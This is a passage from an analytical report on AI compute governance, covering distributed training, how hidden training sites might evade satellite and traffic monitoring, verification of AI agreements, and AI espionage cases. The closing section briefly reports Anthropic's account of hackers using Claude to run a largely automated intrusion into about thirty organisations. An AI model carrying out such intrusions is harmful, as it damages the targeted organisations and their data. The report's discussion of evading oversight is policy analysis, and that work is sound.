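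The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, but did slightly worse than Llama 2 on several tests of common sense. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and was trained on almost twice as much data, so the distributed method didn't ruin the model. But the comparison is loose because the two models used different data and training recipes, and by 2026 matching Llama 2 didn't mean a model was near the frontier.

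The reported speeds are also puzzling. Uploading one compressed update of about 2 gigabytes at the stated limit of 110 Mbps would take about 145 seconds, twice the time reported for the whole exchange, and each participant also had to download the others' updates. Perhaps the limit applied to each chip, or should have been given in megabytes per second rather than megabits. Covenant-72B is therefore weak evidence that home-speed connections are enough to train a model of this size.

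Anyone with suitable chips could join the run without permission, so the organisers had to expect bad contributions. A program tested samples of the updates to see whether they improved the model, and scaled down unusually large updates. These checks partly address the worry that a corrupted update from one site could damage the whole model. They would probably catch crude sabotage but could miss a hidden flaw that leaves test results unchanged.

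Covenant-72B was still the largest published run based on DiLoCo in May 2026, according to Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a larger model, with 100 billion weights, that Macrocosmos trained on 48 single chips in five American data centres. The company stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money, so the run used about 1/700 as much computing as Covenant-72B. The company 0G claims to have scaled its own method to a model with 107 billion weights, but a larger model does not imply a larger training run. In April 2026, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described plans to train a model about fourteen times the size of Covenant-72B on the same network.

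These runs were all by small companies, and large ones may have done much more without publishing it. Epoch AI reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-centre buildings, and that Nvidia tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. A semiconductor analyst quoted by Transformer says Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres with fibre. He takes this as a sign that Microsoft and OpenAI know how to train across them.

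### A few huge sites with their own cables

A company that can afford its own fibre does not need DiLoCo. In Epoch AI's design for a 10-gigawatt run, 23 sites between Illinois and Georgia exchange gradients at every step, as chips in one building would. The run would use 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days, a hundred times more compute than any run known in October 2025, when Epoch AI published the design.

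The design works because steps in such a large run are slow. The model could usefully learn from about 1.1 billion tokens per step, so a new step would start only every 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI allows a twentieth of that, about a quarter of a second, for each exchange. A signal crosses the 4,800 kilometres of fibre in 24 milliseconds, and most of the remaining time is spent sending the data. Because the imagined model has 72 trillion weights, each connection would need to carry 6 million gigabits per second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. The network would still cost only about $410 million, compared with roughly $90 billion for the data centres and $150 billion for the chips.

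Distance therefore isn't much of an obstacle for the richest developers. Epoch AI still expects them to prefer a single campus when they can get enough electricity for one, because each extra site brings its own permits, building crews and points of failure. It expects them to split training across sites mainly for runs above 10 gigawatts.

As the first section noted, satellites could see every site in this design, but one strike could not end the run. The cables would also be hard to hide, since thousands of kilometres of new fibre would need permits from many local authorities. Cutting them might be more effective than a missile strike, because every site has to exchange data every few seconds. But the owner could repair a cut fairly quickly, or switch to a method like Decoupled DiLoCo that tolerates interruptions, so an enemy could easily delay the run but would find it hard to stop.

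### Many small hidden sites

Rahman, who works at MIRI, examines the opposite case, in which a developer tries to evade a strict international agreement. The agreement, of the kind MIRI has proposed, bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires owners to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. The developer uses many groups of chips, or nodes, each small enough to avoid registration. The nodes communicate over 100 Mbps internet connections, and the developer has up to two years. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, far too little for a satellite to detect.

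He then simulates the cheapest arrangement for training runs of several sizes. The last column gives the amount of computing needed to produce an equally good model at a single well-designed site.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Nodes | Hardware cost | Worth after quality adjustment (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (estimate for GPT-4) | 101 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
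| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 6.6 × 10²⁵ (estimate for GPT-5) | 2,880 | $2.3 billion | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Rahman reaches these figures in two stages. The first multiplies the operations the chips perform by an efficiency factor, η, to account for the losses from distribution:

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

The first term, η_H, accounts for the loss when each copy of the model trains alone for H steps between exchanges. For a model with 250 billion weights and H at 50, it is about 0.91, a loss of 9%. Compressing messages, which η_comp accounts for, loses only 1%, based on Covenant-72B. The largest loss usually comes from the copies drifting apart as their number grows. The term for this, η_rep, ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15. The last term, η_act, applies only when several nodes share one copy of the model and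 have to pass intermediate results over the internet.

The second stage corrects for models of the wrong size. For a given amount of computing, there is a best balance between the number of weights and the amount of training data. A small node has little memory, so it can hold only a small model, and the developer has to use the remaining computing to train on extra data, which helps less and less. In the 10²⁵ run, the chips perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations. An efficiency of 0.37 reduces this to 10²⁵, and a quality factor of 0.63 reduces it further to 6.4 × 10²⁴, less than a quarter of the operations performed.

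The losses become severe at the top of the table. In the 10²⁶ run, only a twelfth of the operations count. Going from 101 nodes to 4,706 costs over 40 times as much, but the result is worth less than three times as much.

Slower connections also raise the cost. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about $13 million of hardware at 1,000 Mbps, $31 million at 100 Mbps and $2.8 billion at 10 Mbps. Rahman still considers limiting internet speeds an impractical way to prevent hidden training, because faster connections are cheap compared with the chips and too many customers have them.

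Rahman also doubts that governments could find the nodes by watching internet traffic. Encryption hides the content, leaving only the volume and destination visible. A node can use less than 40 Mbps, well within the capacity of an ordinary American household connection, and need not send data on a regular schedule. He says more research is needed but expects those hiding the nodes to have the advantage. Other automated methods have similar trouble. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites work in which software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from power use and other signals, but the data centres were cooperating, and accuracy falls when a developer divides the training among several providers.

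### Whether hidden nodes could reach the frontier

Rahman's own figures don't support his conclusion that distributed training could produce models "as capable as current frontier models" on hardware below every proposed monitoring limit. After adjustment, the 10²⁶ FLOP run is equivalent to 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the same as the estimate for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The largest run that Epoch AI had estimated by October 2025 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 24 times as much. In December, Epoch AI still used Grok 4 as its example of the largest models, but it also estimated that frontier training compute was growing about fivefold a year. If that growth has continued, the gap is now much wider.

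The gap in ability could be smaller than the gap in computing. A developer in 2026 has better methods than OpenAI had for GPT-4, and GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, used only about three times the adjusted computing of the 10²⁶ run. Rahman also notes that the quality adjustment is too harsh on slightly undersized models, which developers often choose deliberately because they cost less to run. But the model at the top of the table has about 50 times more data than the ideal balance, far more than any developer would choose.

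That much data may not exist. Rahman acknowledges that he assumes an unlimited supply of good text for his largest runs, which he says would need tens of trillions of distinct tokens. The figures for the 10²⁶ run imply around 200 trillion. Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model whose training Epoch AI knew in detail, was trained on a little over 30 trillion. A developer could reuse text, but the model would learn less from each repetition.

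The simulation also extrapolates a long way. Rahman fitted its main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model, then applied them to models up to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B provides one check beyond that range, but with only about 20 copies. The largest simulated runs depend on nodes sharing a model, which few people have tested over the internet. Assuming that this works has a large effect on the results. Estimated efficiency rises from 15% for the run with 625 nodes to 42% for the one with 2,880, where pairs of nodes begin to share a model. Orion-100B shows that sharing can work for two days, but on connections roughly ten times faster than Rahman assumes.

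The two-year limit matters most for the rivalry between the United States and China. A long run makes sense only if progress is slow, because otherwise a competitor can start later with better chips and methods and still finish first. Rahman assumes the agreement has slowed progress to a fraction of its present rate. At today's rate, the same formula gives a limit of about four and a half months. His 34 nodes would do less than a fifth of the work in that time, so without an agreement, a hidden run would need several times as many nodes to be worth doing.

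Maintenance would also be a burden. Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, the roughly 75,000 chips in the 10²⁶ run would have about 36 failures a day, spread across thousands of secret sites. Technicians wouldn't need to visit for every failure, but they would still make many trips.

The evidence is much stronger for smaller training runs. Two nodes are enough for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is only about twice the compute used to train Covenant-72B, so this estimate needs hardly any extrapolation. A strict agreement would therefore have trouble enforcing its lowest limits. That is a serious problem, but it doesn't show that China or the United States could secretly overtake the other with thousands of tiny sites.

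### Medium-sized sites

The 16-chip limit comes from a proposed agreement. Without one, a government hiding from a rival is constrained mainly by what the rival can see. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably detect only sites above about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for 10,000 H100s (see the first section). Sites of that size could hold very large models, and a run would need far fewer sites than under the 16-chip limit, which would avoid most of the losses in Rahman's simulation.

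If a 10-gigawatt network can do 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, then by a rough calculation 100 megawatts can do 5 × 10²⁶ in the same time, the size of Grok 4's training run. That run would need ten 10-megawatt sites if splitting it up caused no loss of efficiency. If losses grow with the number of sites as Epoch AI suggests, it would need about 17, and a run five times larger would need about 130.

A government could manage seventeen sites, with connections at least as fast as those in Google's test across four regions. Medium-sized sites therefore seem a more plausible way to hide a frontier run than Rahman's thousands of nodes, but nobody has published a run that comes close to this. The calculation also puts every site at the 10-megawatt limit. That limit was estimated from public images, and intelligence agencies have better images and other sources, such as records of who bought the chips.

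Such a project would be fairly hard to see and to destroy unless the rival found most of it. If one document or informant revealed every site, the project's protection would depend on how many the rival could hit at once. A rival could reach seventeen sites with a cyberattack or a missile strike much more easily than several hundred.

### What a training run leaves out

All of these results concern pre-training, the stage that needs the most communication between chips. Some later stages, such as reinforcement learning, are easier to spread across sites. Developers now use a lot of computing for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score best. Separate computers can generate these attempts without communicating with each other, and they can use a version of the model that is a few updates old. Epoch AI describes a run called INTELLECT-2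 that collected attempts from more than 800 nodes in this way. As developers shift computing from pre-training to reinforcement learning, fast connections between sites matter less.

Experiments are even easier to spread over many sites. Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, so a rival who found the site of such a run would have missed most of the research that made it possible. If the rival destroyed that site, the developer would lose time and chips but keep what it had learned from its experiments.

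The people involved are harder to spread over many sites than the computation. No training experiment measures how quickly researchers make discoveries when they work at many sites and cannot talk freely, as secrecy would require. Rahman points out that hundreds of locations need a much larger workforce to buy, install and repair equipment than one data centre does, and that any of these people could report the project. A small group would also have to coordinate the run, and an intelligence service that recruited one member could learn where every site was without searching by satellite.

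## Observation: what outsiders can see of real AI projects

Anyone can look up many of the buildings where companies train frontier models. The companies announce them, local newspapers follow the construction, and Epoch AI publishes satellite images with estimates of each site's computing power. Analysts can test the earlier arguments about visibility by comparing what they infer about these sites from outside with what developers later reveal.

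### Where the work is done now

Companies do most of this work. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that they owned most AI supercomputers, and that the United States had most of the world's AI supercomputer performance, followed by China.

At least a dozen American laboratories compete, but much of their computing comes from a few very large sites. The largest that Epoch AI knows of is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. It belongs to SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, and has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. Oracle's site for OpenAI in Abilene has the equivalent of about 1 million, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each have a site with roughly 800,000. These five have 28% of the power capacity of the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one site, so an attacker would face more targets than there are sites in its count.

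China has less computing power than the United States, and outsiders know much less about where it is. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese organisations can use the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 1.8 and 4.8 million.

| Source of computing | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
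| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad that Chinese firms use remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

A second ChinaTalk writer separately estimated the total from the computing that China's models would need, and got almost the same number. ChinaTalk is still confident only that the number is right to within a factor of ten. It raised its estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000 after news of a single plot to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

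More than a third of this computing is outside China, much of it in Southeast Asia. American officials might therefore learn more about some Chinese projects from a cloud company in Malaysia than from satellite images of Inner Mongolia. At present, they would have to rely on the company to share the information voluntarily. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies how much of their computing serves Chinese firms, and none would say. ChinaTalk wants the government to require such companies to identify their customers.

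According to ChinaTalk, delays over long distances probably prevent Chinese developers from using these foreign chips for large training runs. A reader of the article disagreed, and the experiments in the previous section support the reader's view. A foreign cluster could also train a model by itself.

### How Epoch AI measures a data centre

Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts with leads from news, company announcements, social media and other databases. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched satellite images for freshly cleared land and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse by its combination of cooling equipment outside or on the roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

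They then look for permits. American data centres usually need one for air pollution from their diesel generators, and the application may give the number of buildings and the owner's name. If nobody has published the power capacity, Epoch AI estimates it from the cooling equipment:

power for computing = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. They got almost exactly the same answer from the cooling-water flow listed in a permit. To estimate computing capacity from power, they usually have to infer which chips the owner was buying about three months before the site opened.

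Epoch AI thinks that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An error of that size would still let outsiders tell a site with 100,000 chips from one with a million. Epoch AI adjusted the cooling model to fit some of the data it used for checking, so its accuracy at new sites may be lower. Mistaking the type of cooling can cause much larger errors. The model initially gave 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, which is unrealistic for a building of that size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Outsiders would have some trouble repeating the work because Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

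The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a site in Inner Mongolia that Huawei filled with its own Ascend chips. In June 2025, coloured smears on images of the cooling fans showed that the blades were turning, so the first building was running. In March 2026, water vapour rose from that building's cooling towers but not from those of a second building, which still had a crane over it. By May, the second building's fans were turning and cars were parked outside. By August, Horinger had the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, roughly 5% of Colossus 2's computing power.

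Horinger, which uses Huawei chips, gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, compared with about 1,180 at Colossus 2. A developer keeping every site below the 10 megawatts that satellites reliably detect would therefore need about two and a half times as many sites to get the same computing power with Horinger's chips as with Colossus 2's. China's weaker chips make its projects easier to see, unless the developer uses smuggled foreign chips.

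Epoch AI has found few AI data centres in China. Its tracker started with 13 sites, all in the United States, and by December 2026 it covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing, though the true share could be between 30% and 79%. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which uses Epoch AI's data, reports that only three of the 86 sites in an earlier version were Chinese. It attributes this to the limits of open sources rather than to a lack of Chinese data centres. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China had 633 large or very large data centres in 2023, though most of them probably had little to do with AI. Beijing can therefore see far more of America's AI computing in public sources than Washington can see of China's.

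### What a picture of a building leaves out

A satellite can show that a data centre is running but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. As the first section noted, outsiders may not even know which company is using it, because AI companies often keep their rental agreements secret. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* names Google's AI laboratory as the user of a site with the equivalent of 199,000 H100s but marks this as "speculative".

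Some data centres are hard to recognise. Amazon's standard building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips and has no obvious cooling fans outside, although Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power. Sites below 100 megawatts attract less news coverage, and together they could hold a lot of computing power. Chinese substations are often inside buildings, which removes one of the usual clues.

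National electricity statistics would not reveal a hidden project either. By the previous section's rough estimate, 100 megawatts would be enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's. That is less than 0.01% of China's average electricity use, based on Epoch AI's (2025) calculation that 30 gigawatts is about 2.5%.

Analysts can get around some of these gaps by estimating how many chips are made. AI chips need a scarce type of fast memory, which limits how many Huawei can make. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output of computing power would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. This limit on production applies however widely China spreads the chips, but it doesn't cover Nvidia chips that Chinese firms smuggle or rent. A better training method could also reduce the number of chips needed.

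### DeepSeek's R1 as a test case

DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials partly because of what outsiders could see before January 2025. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons through problems at length and had first appeared only four months earlier. American export controls were supposed to prevent China from keeping up this closely. DeepSeek also reported spending less than $6 million on the final training of V3, the model underlying R1, though that excluded earlier experiments and buying the chips.

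Satellites could hardly have given warning of DeepSeek's V3 training run. DeepSeek said that it trained the model for about two months on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for China. A site with that many chips would draw about 2 megawatts, a fifth of the amount that satellites reliably detect. Sales records would not have singled out DeepSeek either, because Chinese customers had legally bought about 116,000 H800s, according to ChinaTalk, and the run used fewer than 2% of them.

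But officials could have learned a lot from public information. DeepSeek had released a preview of R1 in November 2024 and V3 itself in December.

A rough calculation shows why R1 might also have been predictable from past trends, as an analysis cited in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* claimed. By DeepSeek's account, V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 21 months earlier. At the slowest rate of progress that Barnett cites, the computing needed falls threefold each year, so a developer could have matched GPT-4 with about a seventh of the computing by the time V3 came out. V3 was better than GPT-4, so DeepSeek was somewhat ahead of this slow trend.

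This is weaker support for forecasting than it looks. The fastest rate Barnett cites is a sixtyfold reduction each year, which would have cut the necessary computing by a factor of more than a thousand over the same period. Almost any result would have fit a range that wide. The right trend is also much easier to find after the event, so a fair test would use forecasts that analysts wrote down beforehand.

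Officials in Washington also can't tell from a trend which firm will succeed. They might have predicted that some Chinese developer would soon match the American models of a year or two earlier, which is enough for planning export controls but not for deciding which laboratory to sabotage. R1 suggests that officials should read Chinese technical papers more closely, but it doesn't show that they could identify a trend-breaking method in time.

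### What open models and leaks reveal

R1 was an open-weight model, so anyone could download the weights DeepSeek published. Open-weight releases are some of the best evidence about Chinese progress. American experts can test a released model on their own computers, with questions its developer has never seen. They can count its weights, measure how much computing it needs to answer a question, and often read a paper about how the developer trained it. The leading American models are mostly closed, so Chinese experts can ask them questions but cannot examine their weights.

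Analysts can estimate how far behind a Chinese developer is by finding when an American model first achieved the same scores. If the latest Chinese release matches an American model from eight months ago, the gap between releases is about eight months, but outsiders don't know how long the Chinese developer waited before publishing or whether it kept a better model for itself. A model trained on an American model's answers, a practice called distillation, may also score well even if its developer could not have reached that level alone. If Chinese firms stopped publishing their best models, analysts might not be able to tell whether the firms had fallen behind or become secretive.

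Leaks sometimes fill the gaps. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussed his company's computing, its training methods and Huawei's chips in unusual detail. Such remarks still need checking against other evidence, because a founder may exaggerate even in private. The analysis also evaluates the technical plausibility of a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-weight model on 50,000 Chinese chips.

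DeepSeek may soon become easier to watch. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports on plans for a one-gigawatt site, about six times the power of Horinger. DeepSeek's earlier training run was too small to spot by satellite, but this site would be one of the most conspicuous AI sites in China if DeepSeek builds it.

### When AI agents do the research

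Outsiders can also learn about a laboratory from whom it hires, what its researchers publish, and when well-known researchers suddenly stop publishing. These signs will become less useful as AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, do more of the research. A laboratory that uses agents instead of hiring has fewer people for a foreign intelligence service to follow or recruit.

The agents need computing power, so an analyst could look for a company whose computing power grows much faster than its business. This would be difficult because running a research agent looks much like answering a customer's question. A large commercial data centre might hide all 10,000 AI researchers in Hendrycks and colleagues' example among its ordinary customer workloads.

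Hackers might find it easier to spy on a laboratory that relies on AI agents. Human researchers keep many of their ideas in their heads or share them in conversation, while agents leave files that an intruder can copy. A shift from people to agents would therefore favour hacking over informants, and victims are more likely to mistake hacking for preparation for an attack.

### The odds of finding a hidden site

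Suppose that a government spreads a secret training run over n sites, and a rival has a chance p of discovering each one. If the discoveries are independent, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Rahman's simulation used 34 small sites for one hidden run and 101 for a larger one. If p is 5%, the rival has an 83% chance of finding at least one site in the smaller run and a 99% chance in the larger one.

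The rival would learn much less from finding one site than a reader might infer from these percentages. On average, it would find fewer than two of the 34, and its chance of finding half is less than one in a trillion. Each site would contain a few chips and some encrypted traffic. A training site may hold a copy of the unfinished model, but the rival would have to get inside to examine it, and even then might not learn how many other sites there were. Without an agreement that bans unregistered chips, the owner could say that the chips belonged to a small business.

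The rival also has to recognise what it has found. If the country had 5,000 similar computer rooms and the rival examined a random 5% of them, it would look at 250 rooms to find one or two that belonged to the project. A 5% chance of discovery has to cover both finding a room and recognising its purpose, and recognising it may be harder.

The weakest assumption is that each site's discovery is independent of the others. The same people may have bought the chips for every site, or one technician may visit twenty of them. If the rival has a 5% chance of obtaining a complete list of sites and otherwise finds nothing, each site still has a 5% chance of discovery. But the chance of finding at least one of the 34 falls from 83% to 5%, and the chance of finding all of them rises from practically zero to 5%.

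Real projects would probably fall between these extremes. The first discovery could lead investigators to a supplier, whose records would lead them to more sites. A good method of concealment could also work at every site, so a rival who missed the first would miss the rest. An owner worried about missiles should fear a rival getting the complete list of sites more than the loss of one or two, and might accept a greater chance that a rival finds a few sites to keep any single person from knowing every address.

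### What agreed inspections could add

Two studies of verification, which means checking that parties comply with an agreement, explore what governments could learn with some cooperation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Few factories can make advanced chips, so inspectors could register each chip as it left the factory. They could then visit the declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. If inspectors later found unregistered chips, they would not have to work out what the chips were for, because owning them would itself break the agreement.

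A chip register would start with gaps, because it would depend on owners to declare the chips they already had. Even the low end of ChinaTalk's range for smuggled chips is equivalent to about 190,000 H100s, more than 90 times the number of chips DeepSeek used to train V3.

Timing a chip's replies could also show roughly where it is. A server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 4 milliseconds must be within 600 kilometres of the server. Delaying a reply would only make the chip seem farther away. The chip signs its replies with a secret key, but an owner who extracted the key could have another device answer in the chip's place. These checks could show that a chip had not left a country, but not which building it was in.

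Inspectors who know where the chips are must still find out what the chips are doing. A data centre could keep a record of its work, and inspectors could repeat parts of that work on computers both sides trust, then check whether enough time was left over for a secret training run. The records would have to be very complete. A site with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, and DeepSeek used about 2.8 million to train V3, so a site that accounted for 87% of its time could still have hidden a run of that size.

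One proposal in the study targets distributed training. Inspectors would let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate freely with each other but limit their connection to the outside world. Text answers need very little data, so the chips could still serve customers, but they could not exchange training updates efficiently with other sites. Newer methods compress those updates by thousands of times, so the limit would have to be very low. A low limit might still be effective, since slow connections made Rahman's hidden runs far more expensive.

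*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale computing. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and each country's own intelligence services. Satellite images would only supplement these. The working paper, based partly on 18 expert interviews, concludes that several methods together could eventually give governments confidence, but that a determined state could probably still get around the technical ones.

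The technical methods may also be years away. Ansari cites an estimate that security features for chips need 18 months to four years of development, then another four years to become common enough. If chipmakers had started in April 2026, when he wrote, most chips would have these features between late 2031 and 2034. He also finds no published study of how often observers using power measurements would mistake other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, for AI training.

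Methods that rely on people need less preparation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If each of 200 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 87%, but with 20 people it would be 18%. Dispersed sites need more staff, which helps inspectors, but AI agents could reduce the number of researchers who know what the project is for.

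These methods may also fail together. A government that watches its citizens closely could frighten potential whistleblowers and coach the staff whom inspectors interview. Other countries would then have to rely on spies for human sources, although inspections were meant to reduce the need for spying.

### Secrets and targets

Governments may refuse even inspections that would work. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, so inspectors would need extensive access to check an agreement. But AI is also part of so many other systems that this access would expose commercial and military secrets. Inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but inspectors who examined an AI model's code and training data might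 learn how an army planned to use it.

Vaynman and Volpe therefore think that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would not work for the most capable models. They suggest that leading governments and companies form a "cartel" to make military AI look different from civilian AI, for example by running the two on separate hardware. They cite long-range rockets as a precedent. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s, the missiles were in hardened underground silos and the space rockets remained above ground, so the two were easy to tell apart.

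Such markings would help a rival recognise an AI-controlled weapon, but they would not show how close a commercial laboratory was to AGI. Vaynman and Volpe worry less about this because they expect companies to publicise their breakthroughs and rivals to reach them at nearly the same time. They cite DeepSeek as evidence that China is keeping pace. Their expectation is reasonable while companies make money by selling their best models, but much less so if a company keeps its best model to itself to speed up its own research.

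Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about protecting secrets. A secure computer could run an agreed test on a model and report only the result, so an inspector would not have to read the model's code. Some Nvidia chips already offer a basic version of this, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-equipped government. Vaynman and Volpe's objection to inspecting models is strong for now, but much of it would disappear if engineers solved this problem.

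Inspection can also help an attacker. Karl Mueller notes in the same collection that openness about AI may reduce a rival's suspicions but tends to improve its ability to attack. In the earlier example of a dispersed project, the rival put the chance of a real bid (q) at 40%, and an attack had a 50% chance of success (s). With L at 100 and K at 30, q × s × L was 20, which is less than K, so the rival did not attack. If inspection raised s above 75% while q stayed at 40%, q × s × L would exceed K and the rival could attack.

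Inspectors then visit every site and find nothing alarming, so q falls to 10%. They also learn where everything is, so s rises to 90%. The left side is now 9, and both countries are safer. But the reassurance goes out of date as soon as the inspectors leave. If the agreement collapses a year later and the rival's suspicion returns to 40%, it will still know where the data centres are, because they stay in place for years. The left side then becomes 36, and an attack is worthwhile.

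Beijing would learn less about potential targets from a register than Washington would, because Epoch AI already publishes the locations of America's largest AI sites. China might accept checks that recorded only the region each chip was in, which would let Washington count China's chips without learning their addresses. But inspectors would still have to go inside the buildings to find out what the chips were doing.

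## The record of AI espionage and how the two governments reacted

Governments depend on spies where inspectors cannot go, and some of that spying has become public. Most of the published cases concern Chinese copying of American work, and they come from American companies, prosecutors and intelligence agencies. That doesn't prove that China spies more, because American prosecutors have to present evidence in open court, while neither country announces its own successful break-ins. If each country ran 100 operations against the other's AI developers, and 40 of the Chinese operations but only 5 of the American ones became public, the public record would contain eight times as many Chinese operations.

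The public cases are also better evidence about copying than about spying to assess a rival's progress. Copying thousands of files or opening thousands of accounts leaves traces and gives the victim a reason to complain, while someone who only reads a rival's test results may never be noticed. Deterrence depends mostly on assessment, so the cases most relevant to it are probably missing from the public record.

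### An insider at Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal cloud account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents explained how Google links thousands of chips into one supercomputer, including details of its own AI chips, its network cards and the software that divides up the work. They could have helped a competitor build a training cluster, but they would have revealed little about how good Google's next model was.

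The Chinese start-up Rongshu offered Ding a job as chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own firm, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes Zhisuan's promise, in a company document, to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. In November 2023 he pitched his product on stage in Beijing, according to The Wire China (2026). While he was in China promoting the firm, he had an intern use his Google identity card to make it seem that he was at work. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

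Ding's theft was unskilled. He kept the files in Google's own cloud service and advertised his plans in public, and the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Even so, he kept his job and the files for about 19 months after he began copying them. A careful thief working for an intelligence service could probably do better and might never be tried.

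The evidence that Ding stole trade secrets is strong, but the evidence of a state role is much weaker. In January 2026, a jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which required proof that he knew or intended that China's government would benefit. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions but threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. Ding had applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, but only in late 2023, months after the copying.

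On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, and the judge thought that too lenient. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyer had told the jury Ding never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them. If that is true, China may have gained nothing from the theft.

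After the verdict, a senior FBI official said that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". Nearly seven months later, the judge found the evidence for a state connection too weak. Leaders in a crisis could not wait that long and would have to act on the first account they received.

### An intrusion run mostly by AI

In September 2025, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, discovered that hackers were using Claude to break into organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a few of them. They stole login details and a large amount of private data. Anthropic has "high confidence" that the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group.

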